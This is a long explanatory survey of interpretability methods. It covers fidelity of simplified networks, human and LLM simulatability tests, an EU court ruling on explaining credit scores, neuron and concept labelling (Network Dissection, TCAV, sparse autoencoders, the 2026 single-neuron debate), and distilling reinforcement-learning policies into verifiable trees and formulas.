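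The first task was to complete sequences of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )", with 20 kinds of bracket. One layer used lists of 32 numbers to find the bracket that needed closing. Friedman and colleagues kept only the four directions in which these lists varied most. The simplified network's predictions nearly always matched the original's on bracket patterns from training. The original also handled new patterns almost perfectly, but the simplified network often differed from it on these. The simplification kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions.

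Another simplification made the layer use only the bracket it had scored highest. The resulting network did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting, so someone studying the simplified network would instead have overestimated how well the original handled it.

The gap also appeared in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. But more deeply nested Java showed no clear gap, and the gap varied with the type of prediction. In the worst case, simplifying one component reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages.

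Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied inputs might close some of these gaps. They caution that their networks were small and that they simplified one component at a time.

### Can people predict the model?

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's outputs. In forward simulation, participants studied examples and then predicted the outputs for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input and its output, then predicted the output for a changed version of that input.

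Participants first made predictions without explanations, as a baseline. The test inputs differed from the explained ones, so an explanation could not reveal the answer. The model was right on half the test cases and wrong on the other half, so knowing the correct answer was not enough to predict the model's output. Participants also had to answer every question, unlike those in the Anchors study.

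The 32 undergraduates gave more than 2,100 responses about film reviews and income records. LIME raised participants' accuracy by 11.25 percentage points on the income records (p = 0.014) but by only 0.99 points on the reviews. Anchors raised it by 5.01 points on the income records and 1.71 points on the reviews, but neither gain was statistically significant. A method that compared each input with a typical example raised accuracy by 9.53 points in counterfactual simulation (p = 0.032). Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

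Even the two positive results are fragile, because Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, and about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance if no method worked. The margins of error are also wide, so the study could have missed moderate benefits.

Recent studies have begun testing explanations that language models write about their own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a model's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version of it. People predicted better when they also saw the model's explanation. The explanation also helped language models acting as judges, raising accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. The judges could decline to answer, so some of that gain may come from their guessing more often.

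Replacing human participants with language models makes such tests cheap but creates problems. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers with the help of LIME and other explanations. The explanations made little difference, apparently because the language models mostly classified the texts themselves. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% without explanations or examples.

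Replacing the class names with neutral labels was supposed to prevent this, but when Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only named the predicted class, it beat every real method. It revealed what the labels stood for but nothing about how the classifier worked.

Explanations can also raise confidence without improving predictions. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), language-model judges choosing among four size categories were right 35.8% of the time without explanations and 39.2% of the time with SHAP scores, performance figures and a written narrative. The difference was not significant, but the judges' average stated confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.92.

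*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats predicting a model's output as only a minimum requirement, because people who can do this do not necessarily make better decisions with the model.

### What the European court required

The Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract received an explanation that did not match the decision. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the credit assessor told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good, but its actual assessment was that she could not afford the contract.

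A court-appointed expert in Vienna wanted the company to disclose the woman's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could check the calculation.

The European court interpreted the law differently. It held that the customer has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither the bare formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this, and the company must give an explanation even if the system is complex.

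The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A local surrogate could help find such changes, but the company can check them directly by running the altered data through its own system. The words "actually applied" are harder for a surrogate to satisfy because they require faithfulness as well as fidelity. The court did not discuss surrogates, so it is unclear how closely one would have to follow the original system.

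Companies cannot avoid the duty simply by claiming a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the court held that EU law does not allow this blanket rule.

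## Naming neurons and directions inside networks, from 2017

LIME and TREPAN treat a network as a black box, so their explanations can match its outputs without describing anything inside it. In 2017 two research groups began labeling a network's internal parts with ordinary words. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues named single neurons, the individual positions in a layer's activation. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues named directions, which combine many neurons. Both groups worked on image classifiers and needed people to supply the words and example pictures. Since 2023 language models have written many of the labels. Researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to label single neurons.

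### Matching neurons to labelled pixels

In the image networks that Bau and colleagues studied, a neuron produces a grid of values for each picture, one per region. A neuron that detects lamps should have its highest values where the lamps are. To check many concepts at once, the researchers merged several collections of labelled pictures into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of its labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

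They ran every Broden picture through the network. For each neuron, they found the cut-off that its values exceed at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection. They then enlarged each grid to the size of its picture and marked the pixels above the cut-off. If M(x) is the marked area in picture x and L(x) is the area labelled with a concept, the neuron's score for that concept is

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

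IoU stands for "intersection over union". It is the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled, divided by the number that are at least one of the two, with both counts taken over all the pictures. Suppose a neuron's marked areas total 10,000 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 30,000, and 4,000 pixels are in both. The union is 36,000 pixels, so the score is 4,000/36,000, or about 0.11.

Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if it scores above 0.04, and if several concepts pass, they keep the one with the highest score. A convincing match would need a higher threshold, but scores are also limited because the marked area is only about 0.5% of the collection. A concept that covers 5% of the collection can score at most about 0.1, even if every marked pixel falls inside the label.

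They checked the labels with human raters. In the last such layer of a network trained to recognise places, raters agreed with earlier human descriptions of 194 of the 256 neurons. For these neurons, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, where neurons respond to simple colours and textures, raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. Some disagreements were about which of two fitting words to use, as with one neuron that people labelled "windows" and the method labelled "chequered".

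Another experiment tested whether individual neurons are easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons, since an earlier study had found no difference. Bau and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, so that each new "neuron" was a mixture of all the old ones. The rest of the network can undo such a rotation exactly, so the classifications need not change. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, which showed that training had aligned concepts with individual neurons far more than chance would.

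The method can identify only concepts that Broden contains. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron scores poorly if it detects a concept missing from the collection. A low score can therefore mean either that the neuron is meaningless or that Broden lacks the concept it detects.

### Concept vectors and the TCAV score

Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), lets users define their own concepts. It starts with a set of pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. Neither set has to come from the network's training data. For one test, Kim and colleagues used just 30 pictures per concept from a search engine.

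Next, a linear classifier is trained to separate the two sets by their activations φ(x) at one layer, as in the recipe for concept vectors described earlier. The resulting concept vector v has length 1 and points from "random" towards "striped".

TCAV then asks how the network's score for a class, such as "zebra", would respond to a tiny push in that direction. If h turns the activation into the zebra score, the sensitivity for picture x is the directional derivative

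S(x) = lim [h(φ(x) + εv) − h(φ(x))] / ε = ∇h(φ(x)) · v

with the limit taken as ε shrinks to zero. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the zebra score rises as each number in the activation increases. A positive S(x) means that making the activation slightly more "striped" raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which this holds:

TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

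In an invented example, the layer has only two numbers, the vector for "striped" is v = (0.6, 0.8), and there are five zebra pictures.

| Zebra picture | Gradient of the zebra score | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 |
| 5 | (3, 0) | 1.8 |

For the first picture, S(x) is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The second picture counts as much as the first, although its sensitivity is a tenth as large.

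Even a random set of pictures produces a vector with a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues therefore train the concept's vector many times, typically 500, each time against new random pictures. They keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5, the score expected if the direction were unrelated to the class.

Suppose five runs for "striped" give scores of 0.8, 0.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.8, and a t-test against 0.5 gives a p-value of about 0.009, below the threshold of 0.025 (the usual 0.05, halved because Kim and colleagues correct for two hypotheses). A meaningless concept might give 1.0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.0 and 0.8. Despite the perfect score in one run, its average of 0.52 is not significantly different from 0.5.

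Passing the test shows that an effect is consistent, but not that it is large. With 500 runs, even an average score of 0.53 would pass if the standard deviation were 0.2. Yeh and colleagues also point out that several concepts may each be mildly related to a prediction while the most important one remains undiscovered.

### Zebras, captions and eye disease

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers. As expected, red mattered for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra". The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender. In one layer "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but it failed the significance test.

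The plausibility of these results is weak evidence, so Kim and colleagues also built a case where they could check the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written at the bottom. The captions were always correct for one network and increasingly random for the others. They then removed the captions and measured accuracy, which should stay high only if a network had relied on the picture rather than the caption. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched the results of this check. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture.

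Fifty people used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, to judge which of two concepts was more important. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Yeh and colleagues later wrote that people given TCAV scores almost always got the answer right, but Kim and colleagues describe no test of people using TCAV scores.

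The medical experiment used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the signs doctors look for had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade also had a high score. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the high score suggested a possible cause. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

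### How far the examples decide the answer

Kim and colleagues' significance test varies the random pictures but keeps the concept's own examples fixed. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022) varied the examples as well. They used two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103 pictures), to explain a single network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene.

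They used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, and 60 of them received very different labels. One neuron was labeled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. They also used TCAV to compute vectors for 32 concepts from each collection. The classifiers behind these vectors worked well, on average ranking a picture with the concept above one without it more than 85% of the time. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

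The explanations from a simple surrogate built from concepts also varied with the dataset. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets cause this variation. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k's, and "dog" appeared in the explanation of cornfields produced with Pascal. The researchers recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data, although few datasets have the necessary labels.

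They also questioned whether the concepts were simpler than the decisions they explained. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network first detects the fixtures and then infers the room. But on a measure that adjusts for how common each label is, "bathroom" scored 43.3, "toilet" 39.9 and "shower" only 18.8. For all ten scenes they examined, the explanation included at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. Across the collection, the median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes.

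Some of this gap may come from the data. Bau and colleagues report an average of 491 pictures per object label in Broden, and 1.6 million pictures for the 365 classes in the scene collection, or about 4,400 per class. A toilet classifier trained on ten times as many pictures might do much better. The result still undermines the assumption that a network must recognise a scene by recognising its familiar parts.

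Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested 125 people. Participants marked which concepts appeared in a picture, saw how their choices changed the explanation's scores for four classes, and guessed which class the network had chosen. With 8 concepts, they recognised 71.7% of those present and took 17.4 seconds per picture. With 32, they recognised 56.8% and took 46.2 seconds. The class that scored highest on their marked concepts matched the network's choice in 64.8% of cases with 8 concepts and 63.6% with 32, barely above the 60.0% achieved by participants who had only seen example pictures.

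They conclude from this that explanations should use at most 32 concepts. That limit is based mostly on what participants preferred: 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. No participant did the recognition task with more than 32. Even so, methods of the time used hundreds of concepts, or all 1,197 in Broden, and it is hard to see how a person could check that many.

### Labels written by language models

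Network Dissection and TCAV can only test words that somebody has already thought of. The bank in the loan example could not use TCAV to test for relay accounts until someone had noticed them. A method that starts from the neuron and searches for a description might reveal the pattern.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They first showed it passages of text along with a neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word), and it wrote a short label. Then GPT-4 received the label without the activations and estimated how strongly the neuron would respond to each token in other text. The label's score measures how well these simulated activations match the real ones:

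score = correlation(real activations, simulated activations)

A label that predicted the neuron's ups and downs perfectly would score 1, and one with no predictive value would score about 0. This is a simulation test like those Hase and Bansal ran with students, except that a language model makes the predictions and they are about a neuron.

OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A little over 1,000 labels, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI's summary, the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 came up with counterexamples and revised its labels. OpenAI also acknowledges that a neuron may represent a single concept for which people have no word, in which case no short label will score well.

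High scores can also mislead, because a label such as "years" might predict a neuron's strongest responses well even if the neuron does not respond to most dates. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether each neuron responded to all the text that fitted its GPT-4 label and to nothing else. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates.

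### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many researchers attributed these poor labels to the neurons themselves. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. Its example was a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons.

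A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these combinations. It is a small second network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of learned directions:

activation ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The vector b and the directions d are the same for every input, while the numbers z vary. Training makes the sum as close to the real activation as possible while keeping nearly all the z at zero. One typical setup has four times as many directions as the activation has numbers, with at most 64 directions active at a time. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers hope it stands for one concept.

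A feature has no name at first, so researchers label it as they would a neuron, by showing a language model the passages where it is most active. *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an automated pipeline for labelling features in an open model from Meta. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted up to 34 million features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, too many to label by hand, and found readable ones among them. Natural language autoencoders, a later method, skip the features and describe a whole activation in sentences.

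Unlike neurons, the features found by a sparse autoencoder depend on the autoencoder as well as the network being explained, so training the autoencoder again can give different features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite an earlier finding that about 70% of features differ between two training runs that start from different random numbers. In GPT-2, they found that 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

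They traced this to a single direction that accounts for up to 99.9% of the variation in some models' activations. Each run rebuilds that direction from a different set of features. The direction also inflates the usual measure of quality, since one autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed a third of the variation outside that direction. Removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of recurring top features to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models, but the share across all features stayed between 44% and 68%.

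A readable label does not even show that the network has learned anything. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They want researchers to test every finding against explicit alternatives. A random network is an obvious alternative to include, because any label that fits it equally well cannot describe something learned in training.

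### The 2026 dispute over single neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had abandoned neurons by mistake. He had started OpenAI's labelling project and helped find one of the circuits that made superposition convincing, but he now believes researchers misread that evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an *MIT Technology Review* article, he says the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share.

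Cammarata's general explanation is that a neuron comes to detect new patterns during training, each related to the one before. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The final set of patterns looks arbitrary to someone who has not seen how it developed.

Cammarata's best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that roughly 90% of these have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. OpenAI's 2023 project had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to newer models and better tools.

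He warns against taking the 90% figure too literally, because it depends on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what one treats as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An inventive person can find something in common between almost any two subjects, so a unifying explanation deserves little weight until it predicts new responses.

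Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, ran such tests on a newer Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions, which a judge model used to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, which is seldom close to a neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that this method could have repaired.

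They also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models. As models grow, the share of neurons they need falls, but the number rises. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needs about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. A full account of one token in the largest model would therefore involve reading about 286,000 labels, far more than 32.

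Narrower questions can be answered with relatively few neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. They also found that neurons describe a computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it respond. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 responds to seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automatic label based on the inputs did not mention John.

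Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for readability, but it does not confirm Cammarata's 90%, because they counted individual contributions. A neuron that adds one concept in one case and an unrelated concept in another would not be counted as mixing concepts in either. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A fact is usually spread over many neurons, but most of them represent something related to it.

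*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that the field can make sense of less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Hilton's estimate can be right even if most neurons have clear labels, because labels for individual neurons do not explain how hundreds of thousands of them work together. Experiments published since the essay make it hard to argue that interpreting single neurons is hopeless. The 90% figure is much less certain, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

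### What a label leaves unproved about use

A label based on activity describes when a part of the network responds, but not what the rest of the network does with that response. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that responds to full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The label "full stops" would fit equally well in both cases. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether neurons carried the labelled concept into the model's output, and found little or no causal effect even for neurons with the most confident labels.

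Concept vectors have the same problem, because a classifier can find a concept in the activations that the network never uses. This also limits what probes for chess concepts in AlphaZero can prove. TCAV does better because it measures an effect on the output, but its vector may contain more than the concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because CEOs are often pictured in suits. If pushing an activation along that vector changed an output, either the job or the clothing could be responsible. The push may also produce an activation that no real picture would.

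Changing the neurons themselves gives stronger evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activated them and what they added to the output. Adding these neurons' outputs steered a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering shows that a neuron can change what a model does, but not whether the model relied on that neuron in an ordinary conversation. Testing this requires changing the neuron's value in that conversation, as interchange interventions do by replacing it with the value from another input.

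In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes Goodfire's results but notes that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate behaviour nobody had yet seen. A label tested on ordinary text may fail on the unusual inputs where such behaviour appears.

Suppose the bank found a neuron that responded to all 100 applications with relay accounts and to no others. "Relay accounts" would be a perfect label for it, but the neuron might have no effect on the decision, because the refusals might depend on other neurons that respond to the same transfers. Before telling applicants that the accounts were the reason, the bank would have to replace the neuron's value with one from an ordinary application and check whether the network still refused the loan.

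## Copying policies into trees and programs, from 2018

Policies are harder to copy than a bank's loan network. The bank can check a surrogate one application at a time, because refusing one applicant does not change who applies next. But each action of a robot or a game-playing program changes the state in which it chooses the next one, so a copy that makes one mistake may end up in a situation the original never met.

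If a copy agrees with the original on 98% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance that the two agree for 100 steps in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Many disagreements are harmless, since a car can often pass an obstacle on either side. But 98% fidelity, which would be excellent for a copied classifier, is not enough to tell whether a robot running a copied policy will stay upright.

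### How small errors grow

The plainest way to copy a policy is the usual one for surrogates, fitting a readable model to the original's recorded decisions. Suppose the copy errs with probability ε per step while it stays in familiar states, and an episode (one run of the task) lasts T steps. In the worst case, the first error leads somewhere unfamiliar and the copy gets every later step wrong too. An error at the first step then spoils T steps, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is at most

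ε · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] ≈ εT²/2

With an error rate of 0.1%, this comes to about 5 steps in an episode of 100 and about 500 in an episode of 1,000, so a task ten times as long allows a hundred times as many such steps.

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", expands the training data to include the states that the copy's own mistakes lead to. The method comes from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), which tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. The researcher runs the current copy, records what the original would have done in each state the copy reached, adds these states and actions to the data, fits a new copy, and repeats.

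Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, bound the loss under DAgger by uTε plus a remainder that hardly grows with T, the episode length. The error rate on states the copies visit is ε, and u is the most that one wrong action can lose if the original policy takes over straight afterwards. If a wrong action loses at most three steps, an error rate of 0.1% makes uTε 0.3 steps in an episode of 100 steps and 3 steps in an episode of 1,000. But if one wrong action can end the episode, as when a balanced pole falls, u grows with T and the bound is quadratic again.

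*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compared rules fitted once to a network's recorded decisions with rules fitted using DAgger. On LunarLander, a simulation of landing a craft softly by firing its engines, the original network scored 221. The rules fitted once scored between −467 and −240 and crashed the craft, even though the more detailed rule sets agreed with the network more often on the recorded states. The rules fitted with DAgger scored from −201 for the coarsest set to 155 for the finest. DAgger made almost no difference on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed arm, where small errors tend to correct themselves.

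### VIPER and the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats all disagreements with the original policy alike. Bastani and colleagues constructed a task in which choosing the policy with the highest fidelity means choosing one that earns no reward. That policy disagrees with the original in only about 1/T of the states, where T is the length of the task, while another disagrees in a fixed share of states, however long the task, and earns almost the maximum.

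Their algorithm, VIPER, uses information that DAgger ignores. Many trained policies come with an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the original policy afterwards. Let V(s) be this value for the original's own choice. VIPER gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where the minimum is over all available actions. The weight is the most that a wrong action could cost in that state.

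Take a cart that must keep a pole balanced and earns one point per step. With the pole upright, suppose the right push leads to 100 more points and the wrong one to 99, because there is time to recover. The weight is 1. With the pole leaning far over, the right push might lead to 80 points and the wrong one to 2, which gives a weight of 78. The second state is then 78 times as likely to enter the training set. The algorithm runs as follows:

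1. Run the network for some episodes and record each state with the network's action.
2. Draw a training set from all the records so far, picking states in proportion to their weights.
3. Fit a decision tree to this set with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm.
4. Run the tree, record the states it reaches with the action the network would take there, and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in testing.

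Some networks output action probabilities without any estimate of reward. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability in place of Q.

With the weights included, the bound on the loss becomes Tε, where ε is the weighted training error. The penalty u is now part of ε, so the bound grows in proportion to T only if the copy is accurate where mistakes do the most harm. The proof also requires a model with a convex loss function, which decision trees do not have, so for trees it motivates the method but does not guarantee the result.

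Bastani and colleagues report that VIPER's trees, each with fewer than 1,000 nodes, earned perfect scores on the Atari game Pong, a simplified Pong and pole balancing. DAgger's trees were about ten times as large. *MAVIPER* (2022) extended the method to several agents acting together. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires.

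Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, copy a policy by dividing the states into regions and fitting a linear rule in each. They add regions where the copy's action has the lowest estimated value. Unlike VIPER, they do not compare this value with that of another action in the same state. In a state where every action is bad, the method can therefore add rules that bring no improvement.

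### Proofs about a tree and tests of a network

Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. In their simplified Pong, a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the fourth side. Five numbers describe the state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle. According to their poster, VIPER turned a 600-neuron network into a 31-node tree.

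Each path through such a tree is a short list of inequalities, and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, so one large logical formula can describe the whole game. Proving that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always gets back there within 40 steps is enough to show that the paddle never misses. A solver checked this in under five seconds and found a counterexample, a ball starting on the right that the paddle failed to reach. Making the paddle slightly longer fixed the fault.

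The proofs for the other two games were more limited. For pole balancing, Bastani and colleagues used an approximation of the physics. For Atari Pong, they had no equations for how the game behaves, so they could check only whether small changes in the input would change the action.

In this approach the tree replaces the network as the controller. The path through the tree determines the action, so the explanation is faithful by construction, and a proof about the tree applies to the controller in use. If the tree performs the task well, it hardly matters whether it still agrees with the network. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another no longer applies, because the tree is the only model in use.

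In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) copied the policies of simulated drones into decision trees while leaving the original networks in control. The drones exchange messages as they hunt for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. Each drone observes 14 numbers, and trees that used only these matched 78.2% of the networks' actions. Farooq and Iqbal then designed 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within radio range. Trees that used these features matched 97.9% of the actions for a team of five, and each drone's tree had about 1,800 internal nodes.

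They translated the trees into a form that PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events, could check against 18 requirements. The drones met 16, including all five on safety. For example, the probability of a collision was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The drones captured all three targets in 43.8% of episodes, short of the required 50%.

These figures describe the trees. Episodes last up to 200 steps, and if errors were independent, a tree with 97.9% fidelity would agree with its network throughout a 200-step episode about 1.4% of the time. Farooq and Iqbal prove that the probability of an accident under the networks is at most the probability under the trees plus Tε. With their numbers, this bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

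They therefore also ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of these episodes, and the three safety probabilities they compared differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between trees and networks. The rate of capturing all the targets differed by 4.4 points. Only 7% of the disagreements arose when another drone was dangerously close, which helps explain why the safety figures matched so closely. But the evidence about the networks comes from these test runs, which don't require a tree.

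### Programs and formulas

A tree node usually compares one input with one fixed number, so some simple behaviours take many nodes to express. For example, steering in proportion to the distance from the centre of the road takes many small steps in a tree but only one multiplication in a formula.

In 2018 Abhinav Verma and colleagues proposed writing policies as short programs. The designer supplies a small programming language and a template, such as "if this condition on the sensors holds, use one steering rule, otherwise use another", and a search fills in the conditions and numbers. Searching directly for programs that earn high reward is difficult because a small edit can ruin a program, so the search looks for programs whose actions resemble those of a trained network. It compares them on a set of states and adds the states that candidate programs reach, much as DAgger does. In a car-racing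 simulator, the resulting programs drove more smoothly than the network and did better on new tracks. Bastani and colleagues objected that policies found by program search did worse than networks even at balancing a pole.

In 2021, Mikel Landajuela and colleagues searched for formulas using a neural network that generated them one symbol at a time. Training made the network more likely to generate the kinds that scored best. For robots with several joints, they started from a trained policy and replaced its outputs with formulas one by one. Over eight standard control tasks, the formulas had a better average score than seven deep learning methods. In both projects, the inputs are named sensor readings or physical quantities, and the program or formula can run as the controller.

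Such searches can be slow. Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, trained a transformer to write the formula in one go. They studied artificial-life agents, simulated creatures that wander a grid, eat grass, reproduce and die. A network with 300 weights controls each creature. The network's 11 inputs all have plain meanings: the grass and the other agents in four directions, the grass underfoot, and the creature's own energy and age.

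No correct formulas existed for these networks, so Wang and colleagues generated 450,100 random formulas, recorded each one's outputs on random inputs, and trained the transformer to recover the formula from those outputs. They then applied it to 243 evolved creatures. The transformer took 0.63 seconds per creature on average and produced more accurate formulas than a genetic search that ran for 45 minutes. Formulas could have at most 30 symbols.

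For one creature, the transformer wrote

argmax(grass left, grass up, grass right, age)

The action is the position of the largest of the four values, and the fourth position stands for "down". The creature therefore goes left, up or right, whichever has the most grass, until its age (on a scale from 0 to 1) exceeds all three grass values, and then it goes down. The formula got 3 of 512 test actions wrong.

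This rule is easy to follow, but it does not explain why an old creature should head down. Explaining that requires a model of what each action achieves, such as the symbolic action models that researchers began using for explanation in 2020. The example is also favourable, because Wang and colleagues chose it to illustrate readability. Their 243 creatures were filtered from a pool of 5.6 million to keep only long-lived ones that usually took the action with the greatest energy gain, and such behaviour probably suits short formulas. The test inputs were random, so the accuracy figures do not measure how well a formula would perform in the situations its own actions lead to.

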